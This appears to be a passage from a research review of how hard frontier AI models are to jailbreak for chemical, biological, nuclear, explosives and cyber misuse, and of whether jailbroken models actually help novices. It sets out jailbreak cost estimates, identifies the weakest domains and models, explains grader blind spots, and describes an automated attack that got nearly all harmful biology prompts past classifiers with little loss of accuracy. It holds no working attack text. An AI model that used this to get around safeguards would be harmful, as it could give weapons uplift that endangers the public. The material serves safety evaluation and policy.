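Experience seems to have made attacks more reliable without revealing new weaknesses. Across the five domains on Grok and Gemini, those that were hard to attack at random were usually hard for the expert too, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks.

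### The cost formula

In its simplest form, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts spent on each candidate attack and by the number of candidates the attacker goes through. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker gives each candidate a quick, cheap test first and pays for a full one only if it does well. With their notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

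cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K*₂ − *K*₁)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, at the developer's published rates.
- *K*₁ is the number of requests in the quick test, which is 8.
- *s* is the share of candidates that pass the quick test.
- *K*₂ is the number of requests in the full test, which is 103.
- *N* is the number of candidates.
- *W* is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests, found by adding up each one's probability of doing so.
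- *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and rises as they become variations on one idea.

The correction is there because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness. An attacker searching at random is more likely to find one of ten different weaknesses than that single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the quick test, 20 of 1,000 candidates should pass both tests, and *R* is 2. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate and tests 1,000/20 × 2 = 100 candidates. That takes 1,750 requests and costs $87.50. Without the quick test, it would take 10,300 requests and cost $515.

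The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. An attacker who tries a jailbreak on five requests and succeeds with four can't tell whether it is reliable or lucky. Timm and colleagues want no more than a 5% chance of accepting an attack that works only 75% of the time, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. This gives:

*K*₂ = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

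That rounds up to 103 requests for the imagined attacker, whereas FAR.AI's own final stage used 72. The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and 80% conditions, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates.

If no candidate succeeds, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule of thumb. If a fraction *p* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. They therefore replace *W* with about 3 and get a minimum cost of $14,200.

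That minimum applies to the average cost of a search. If the true rate were exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of the average cost. The 0.3% limit also applies only to random combinations of these 67 building blocks, and a different kind of attack might work far more often.

### Why the headline and appendix prices differ

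Timm and colleagues calculated the headline prices much more simply, by dividing what they spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies that they spent about $3,700 in total. The appendix instead estimates what one attacker would spend to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable, and it applies the correction for near-duplicates.

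| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| Appendix: attacker who runs the quick test first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Appendix: attacker who runs the full test every time | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

The appendix ranges cover the four domains in which each model had universal jailbreaks. The headline figure combines all the domains and counts each jailbreak once, even if it works in several.

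Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini by every method, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always cost the most. The order of the domains is less consistent. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but the appendix lists them at $206, the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains. The figures may differ because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached 75%.

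The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because a jailbreak counted towards the $58 figure even if it was universal in only one domain. None of the jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

These prices differ from what a real attacker would pay, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating anyone's budget. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the lists of harmful content used to grade answers. Timm and colleagues made those lists from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight model, so an attacker who could make similar lists would already have a model that answers harmful requests. The formula also has no term for closed accounts, although the attacker in the invented example above sends 1,750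 harmful requests and might well lose several accounts.

### Chemistry and biology compared

The appendix also gives a separate price for each domain, assuming an attacker who runs the quick test first.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
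| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The figures for Grok and Gemini weaken the argument that one kind of failure predicts another. Chemical and biological weapons are both mass-casualty threats, yet random search found cheap universal jailbreaks for chemistry in both models and none for biology. If failure on chemical weapons doesn't predict failure on biological ones, failure on insults should be an even weaker predictor.

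The comparison between models supports the argument better. Grok and Gemini each failed in four domains, and the other two models failed in none. Outside biology, a model's result in one domain would have been enough to predict its results in the other three. One would expect this if some developers protect their models more thoroughly than others, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

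Filters that block a request before the model answers seem to explain part of the biology result. Timm and colleagues also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the filters blocked it. Where a table cell has two figures, the rates differed between openly harmful requests and technical ones.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
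|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 81% to 83% | 3% to 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 3% | 97% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% to 3% | 81% to 100% | 3% to 20% | 6% to 11% | 81% to 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google's filter blocked almost every biology request but almost no other requests. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026, around the time Marshall and colleagues noticed a new filter on the same model.

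A filter that blocks requests before they reach the model is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it hard to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol's filter let nearly all chemical requests through, but the model still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so its other safeguards must have prevented one. Grok's filter blocked 39% of chemical requests, but breaking the model in chemistry was still estimated to cost only $102.

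The chemistry results also show that a simple refusal test can be misleading. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered none of the 72 chemical requests in ten tries each, but answered seven requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, four about explosives, three about cyberattacks and one about biology. This made chemistry look like its best-protected domain. With jailbreaks, chemistry was among the cheap domains to break, while the same attacks failed on biology.

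The chemistry results call for some caution. The grader wrongly counted 7.6% of failed chemistry attacks as successes, compared with less than 3% in every other domain. The outside experts were also less sure that all the chemical requests were clearly harmful. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between about $100 and more than $14,200.

### Whether the grader hid jailbreaks in biology

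In biology, the grader instead undercounted successes. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and judged 60 of the biology answers to be real successes, but the grader had missed 20 of them. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request might therefore score only about 67%, below the 75% bar.

If the grader's mistakes were independent, a perfect attack would have about an 8% chance of passing by luck, with a score of at least 54 out of 72. An attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 60% on average and have less than a 1% chance of passing. So a jailbreak could get real answers to most biology requests and still not count as universal, though it would be nearly as useful to someone with a weapons project. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology therefore doesn't mean that the models refused most biology requests under attack.

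However, there is good evidence that the grader's errors are not the whole explanation. The grader also missed 27% of real successes on explosives, so a perfect attack should have scored about 73% there, again below the threshold. Yet random search found universal jailbreaks for explosives in both Grok and Gemini. The miss rate is an average over all successful answers, and the best jailbreaks probably get fuller answers, which the grader recognises more easily.

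The same expert-guided method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. Grader error alone is unlikely to explain the drop, so xAI probably improved its biology safeguards between the two versions. Over the same period, the number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

The miss rate is based on only 60 answers, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. A perfect attack would score 77% and usually pass at the low end of that range, but would score 54% and almost never pass at the high end.

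Biology was probably harder to break than chemistry in both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by much less than the prices suggest. This finding covers both random and expert-guided attacks on Grok, but for Gemini it is safest to apply it only to random attacks. A better test would have people recheck the biology answers from every attack that scored between about 50% and 75%.

Missed successes matter less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The red-teamers also read 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review, they found no real successes among them, so the grader had missed none.

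### What Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood

Timm and colleagues say the adaptive attacks they left out can work especially well on the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave acknowledges that the team could have run a harder test.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they require a new search against each live model, which would have cost too much across the many attacks and requests it tested on four models in five domains. An attacker interested in only one model and one subject could afford such a search.

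Other people have broken at least one of these two models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article also says that days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged narrow jailbreak, again for cyberattacks. Neither jailbreak involved biology or chemistry, but GPT-5.6 Sol had passed FAR.AI's test for cyberattacks too.

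The $14,200 minimum can't show which of the two is stronger either, because every model gets that figure in any domain where random search found nothing. Grok 4.5 therefore gets the same figure in biology as Claude Fable 5. In 2025, the UK institute's expert attackers found a tenfold difference between two developers in biology, and a test that stops at $14,200 could easily miss a difference like that.

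The gap between the strongest and weakest models is much better established, and Conley and Chang found a wide gap in longer conversations too. It also seems to persist across versions, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but found many in both versions of Grok.

FAR.AI ran its tests in two separate weeks in the summer of 2026. The results may have changed since then, as may the refusal rates that SecureBio tracks.

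### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used its attacks to create a pass-fail standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds that reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met the first version, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

Failing FAR.AI's standard is more informative than passing it. The standard is based on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer whose model fails has left out something its competitors have shown to be practical. A pass means only that the model resisted this set of attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

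Timm and colleagues recommend reaching the standard with layered safeguards like those OpenAI and Anthropic already use. They also advise developers to train a model not to let users override its safety rules, and to test attacks in combination, since a model that resists two tricks separately may fail when someone uses them together. The strongest safeguards in the test had taken more than a year of this kind of work.

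The standard would be more useful to buyers if it gave a separate result for each domain. Grok 4.5 fails overall, but a hospital worried about biological misuse and a bank worried about cyberattacks would draw different conclusions from its results. FAR.AI's public leaderboard already shows these differences, which a single pass or fail hides.

### Results for newer models

More recent results don't show the same advantage for biology. Gray Swan runs jailbreaking contests and uses attacks from them in its safety tests. Its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using both one-message attacks and longer conversations.

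| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Biological safeguards were slightly easier to break than chemical ones in all three models. Google and OpenAI may have brought their chemical safeguards up to the level of their biological ones, but the two tests also measure different things, since Gray Swan counts individual successes rather than universal jailbreaks. Its biology requests may also be closer to ordinary research than its chemistry requests are, which would make the biology requests harder to block.

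These figures offer some support for the idea that models that fail more often in one area also fail more often in others, since the three models' rates rank in the same order for chemistry and biology. However, both are weapons domains, and neither the tracker's weapons tests nor FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how easily the same attacks produce insults.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, with 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall, from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, even though the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Skill and persistence evidently vary a great deal among people who enter a jailbreaking contest, and the average would-be attacker may well have less of both than these contestants.

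## Whether a jailbroken answer is accurate and helps people

A clumsy insult still offends, but one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure. An attack success rate usually counts both as successes.

The risk of weapons misuse depends partly on how much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, and on how much people can do with its answers even when no safeguards block them. Researchers have measured both, but rarely for chemical weapons.

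### The jailbreak tax

Researchers express the jailbreak tax as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, normally got 64.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, but averaged 39.1% under jailbreaks. The tax was (64.6 − 39.1)/64.6, or about 39%. A tax of 0% would mean the jailbreak didn't reduce accuracy, and 100% would mean the model no longer got anything right.

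Measuring the tax on real weapons questions is difficult because few people can check the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used harmless questions about maths or biology. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse these questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They knew the right answers, so they could check every reply. They left refusals out of the calculation, so the tax measures only how good the answers were.

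Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while one cut accuracy in maths by 92%. How often a jailbreak worked had little relation to how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack could therefore rank first on a benchmark that measures only how often the model answers, and still produce mostly wrong answers.

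The attacks, rather than the safety training, caused the loss of accuracy. When Nikolić and colleagues removed the refusals by training the model further, it kept nearly all of its accuracy.

They also found that the jailbreak tax was about as large for larger models as for smaller ones. If that had held for later models, the tax would have been a lasting protection, because jailbreaking each new model would still have removed much of its ability.

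### Newer models lose much less

It did not hold for the Claude models that Anthropic's researchers tested a year later. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a code. For each jailbreak, the researchers prompted the model in ten ways and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for whatever worked best. They measured the normal score the same way, without a jailbreak.

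Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across all the jailbreaks and tests. Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost an average of 7.7% at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal and jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
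| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |

More than half of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the cloning test. Without that test, the average loss would be about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. An attacker would therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger model than by using the weaker one with no safeguards.

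The main reason seems to be that stronger models can decode the disguised questions. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode them and so never got to the biology, while Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer jailbreaks also tended to degrade answers more, whether or not they used a code.

This may also explain why the two studies disagree about capability. In the most damaging attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tried, another model rewrote the prompt, which could confuse the question in ways that even a very capable model could not undo. Zhu's team used fixed templates and codes, which preserved the whole question for any model able to read it. But the two studies also used very different models, and neither tested this explanation.

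### Recall and reasoning

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tests that required more reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a test required, Zhu and colleagues compared models' scores when they answered immediately with their scores when they could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on a test of biosecurity knowledge and 25 points on a test of graduate-level science. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 12.0% on the biosecurity test and 21.8% on the science test.

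Because there are only five tests, and they differ in subject and length, Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive. If it is real, it helps the defender somewhat. Anyone can look up a fact on the web, so a model that only recalls facts gives little uplift. Working out why an experiment failed takes reasoning, and an attacker would have the most trouble finding that kind of help elsewhere.

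Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools, than when it answers a single question. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks and tried nine jailbreaks. The average jailbreak tax was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The tax was 1.7% for one jailbreak and 75.6% for another.

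The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The agent often dropped its disguise partway through a task, and a real monitor would probably have noticed. Staying disguised throughout might have reduced its accuracy further. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks made for single questions, and a skilled attacker might design one that reduced an agent's accuracy less.

### Attacks that keep the model's abilities intact

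The accuracy lost under the best available attack matters more than the average loss. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack developed at the UK AI Security Institute against Anthropic's latest deployed classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the classifiers on the three protected models, and each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 2%.

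The other 27 jailbreaks were much less useful. The next best got 84% of the prompts past the classifiers on two of the models, but lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate codes got between 52% and 92% through, but lowered accuracy by about a third. Most of the rest almost never got past the classifiers, no matter how much they lowered accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the automated attack degraded the model's answers more as it got better at fooling the classifiers. They found no such relationship across 135 versions of the attack. After testing the second version of their classifiers, Anthropic's researchers had worried that someone would find an attack that degraded answers less, and this attack did.

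Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the tax to argue that a model is safe. That seems right for attackers skilled enough to find an attack like this one. The tax also matters little for a novice using an ordinary jailbreak, because the classifiers will usually block the answer.

But even a small drop in accuracy from jailbreaking could matter in a long project. Suppose an attacker needs 20 pieces of advice, all of them correct, and the model normally gets each one right 95% of the time.

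| Jailbreak tax | Chance that each answer is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 24% |
| 7.7% | 87.7% | 7% |
| 33.1% | 63.6% | 0.01% |

This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Someone with laboratory experience would notice many of the mistakes and ask again, so the errors would delay them more than make them fail, but a novice might not know which answers to question.

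All of these measurements use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar. Multiple-choice tests can also understate the loss, because guessing on the four-option biosecurity questions would still score about 25%. Measured above that baseline, Haiku 4.5's score fell from about 57 points to 30, a loss of 47% rather than the 33% in the table. The correction makes almost no difference for Opus 4.6. A person asking for a procedure gets no list of options, so the loss on real requests could be larger. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of their five tests was about chemical weapons.

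### What models can do in biology

If the best models keep most of their abilities when jailbroken, the danger depends on how capable they were beforehand. By early 2025, the best models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

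Some tests now go beyond questions and answers. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a standard cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and check changes to harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

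These results show what a model can do when experts set the task. They don't measure uplift, because a novice may ask the wrong question, fail to spot a mistake or be unable to carry out good advice. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use the model with a control group who don't.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews two early trials in which people planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND, a US research organisation, tested 45 people, and OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference between the groups. OpenAI's participants used GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

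Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, participants who used that model scored on average 2.53 times as high as the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer errors that would have made them fail.

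A plan can earn most of the points and still fail because of one mistake, and nobody tried to carry these plans out, so the result doesn't show that an attacker with Claude would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, since a real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence.

Some earlier trials had only 8 to 10 participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study with 57 biology novices, some of whom had experience testing language models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most of them did one programming task each, either with or without models. The eight sets of tasks covered virology, molecular biology and laboratory design, and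 the longest task took up to 13 hours. Everyone could search the web, and those working with models could use several leading ones from mid-2025.

The main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the shares of right answers. The adjusted share of right answers rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still got most answers wrong.

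The questions were hard enough that even experts got most of them wrong. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts 22.2%. In molecular biology, experts outscored novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%. But the models alone scored 49.2% on that test, nearly twice as much as novices with models. Novices evidently failed to elicit the models' best answers, or rejected correct ones.

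One task, a long virology problem, showed no benefit from models. Everyone had received the scientific paper it was based on, and the control group scored 58.2% while the model group scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper provided most of the help a model would otherwise have given. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. However, they also mention that a prompt was missing a required section and that models sometimes refused, which makes this result less reliable.

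### How hard the novices found the safeguards

The developers' safeguards were on during Zhang's study, and 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The figure comes from language models that searched the participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, so it counts anyone who didn't mention a problem as having had none. The tasks were dual-use test questions, and a well-designed safeguard should probably let many of them through. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model with Anthropic's stronger biology protections. The study does show that people could get useful help with sensitive biology in 2025 without much trouble, but it provides little evidence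 about whether they could have got help with a weapon, or about today's classifiers.

### The laboratory trial

The largest trial in a real laboratory found much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the web, and the other 76 to use only the web. The models ran without safety classifiers.

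The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of these tasks formed the core of the process. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Web only | Ratio | p-value |
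|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Only the last row is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

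The main result depends on very few people. If one more person with a model had succeeded, the two groups would have been almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times as much.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

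People with models did get further, even when they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step than people without models. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might succeed because of this progress, but the trial can't show that.

The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and some lowered their estimates of the risk, according to a METR post by one of the trial's senior researchers. The forecasts were 27% success with models and 12% without, both far too high. The forecasters had overestimated both what novices could do unaided and what models would add.

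### Why the models helped so little

Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

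People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including on the choice of DNA fragments and assembly method.

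A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but better advice doesn't guarantee that, because participants would still have to follow it. METR suggests running trials like this twice a year, because they take so long that newer models come out before they finish. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute tested the procedures in a laboratory. It also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

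Its finding about written procedures agrees with other evidence that models help most with planning. The finding about laboratory tasks is harder to interpret because Transformer's account gives no control group, sample size or margin of error. A control group matters because some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded with only the web, so success with a model is not enough to show uplift.

None of these trials tested chemistry. The UK institute reports that models are improving quickly at dangerous chemical tasks, but that result doesn't show how much they help people. Little public research measures how much a jailbroken model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The biology results are a poor substitute because chemistry requires different practical skills and its procedures can fail in different ways.

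### The dispute over hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and rarely write down, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, even a perfectly accurate answer from a jailbroken model adds little danger.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, argue that safety assessments put too much faith in this obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

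1. People have succeeded at difficult technical projects without the usual training. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.
2. Such successes depend on elements that someone can describe in words.
3. Language models can supply those descriptions. In the authors' own conversations with three models from 2024, the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.
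4. So models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The evidence is weakest on whether a person can follow accurate guidance. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, but no novice tried to use it. The case of one successful bomber is also little evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts attract less attention. It is also uncertain how much the case applies to growing a virus, since making a bomb is a chemical project.

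Their best reply is that one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make a related point in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

The Active Site trial supports both sides. More than half of the people who had only the web, with no model or teacher, learned to grow cells, which many had expected to require training from a mentor. Five of the 76 people in that group finished all the core tasks. But about 94% of all participants did not, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and simplified versions of some tasks, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Outside the trial, a novice would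 have to find a laboratory, get the materials and carry out the whole project without attracting attention.

An earlier pilot by Anthropic, in 2024, gave similarly mixed evidence. Eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. But everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took to suggest that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had claimed. Because the pilot had only eight participants and easy tasks, its results could at most justify a larger trial, which Anthropic then co-sponsored.

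Peppin and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, doubt the case for concern more generally. They argue that the research is young, often speculative and short on published methods. They also point out that, besides getting information, an attacker must obtain materials, do the laboratory work, test the product and release it. They knew of no study that had connected better information to success at those later stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

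Much of this argument is out of date, because it was written in 2024 about models such as GPT-4, and larger effects on planning and problem-solving have appeared since. Even in 2024, small trials that found no significant difference were weak evidence that models did not help. The estimate of 30,000 people can also support the opposite conclusion, because the worry is that models will make that group larger.

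But the laboratory trial confirmed their main warning. It was the first large experiment of the realistic, properly controlled kind that Peppin and colleagues had asked for. Models that beat experts on written tests did not clearly help novices finish the work, so estimates of the danger based on test scores would have been much too high.

On balance, a lack of hands-on skill seems to be a real barrier for novices, though it was never much of one for people who already had the training. Some of what seemed to be lack of skill in 2025 was bad advice from the models, and that part of the barrier is shrinking as models improve.

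People with skills between those of a novice and an expert may gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology could benefit more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They would also be better able to correct the errors that a jailbreak introduces. The Active Site trial could not test this well, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice. METR says that trials with teams of experts would be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define, but argues that researchers should start piloting them now.

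## What records of real use show

In an uplift trial, researchers choose the participants and set the task, whereas developers' records show who asks about weapons on their own initiative and what those people do when a model refuses. Hardly any of this material was public until the summer of 2026, when a newspaper investigated ChatGPT and Anthropic published two reports on its own models.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

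On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. The newspaper's sources included current and former staff of OpenAI and other leading AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Far fewer people may have asked about the weapons that worry developers most, which, unlike poisons, can spread from one victim to the next.

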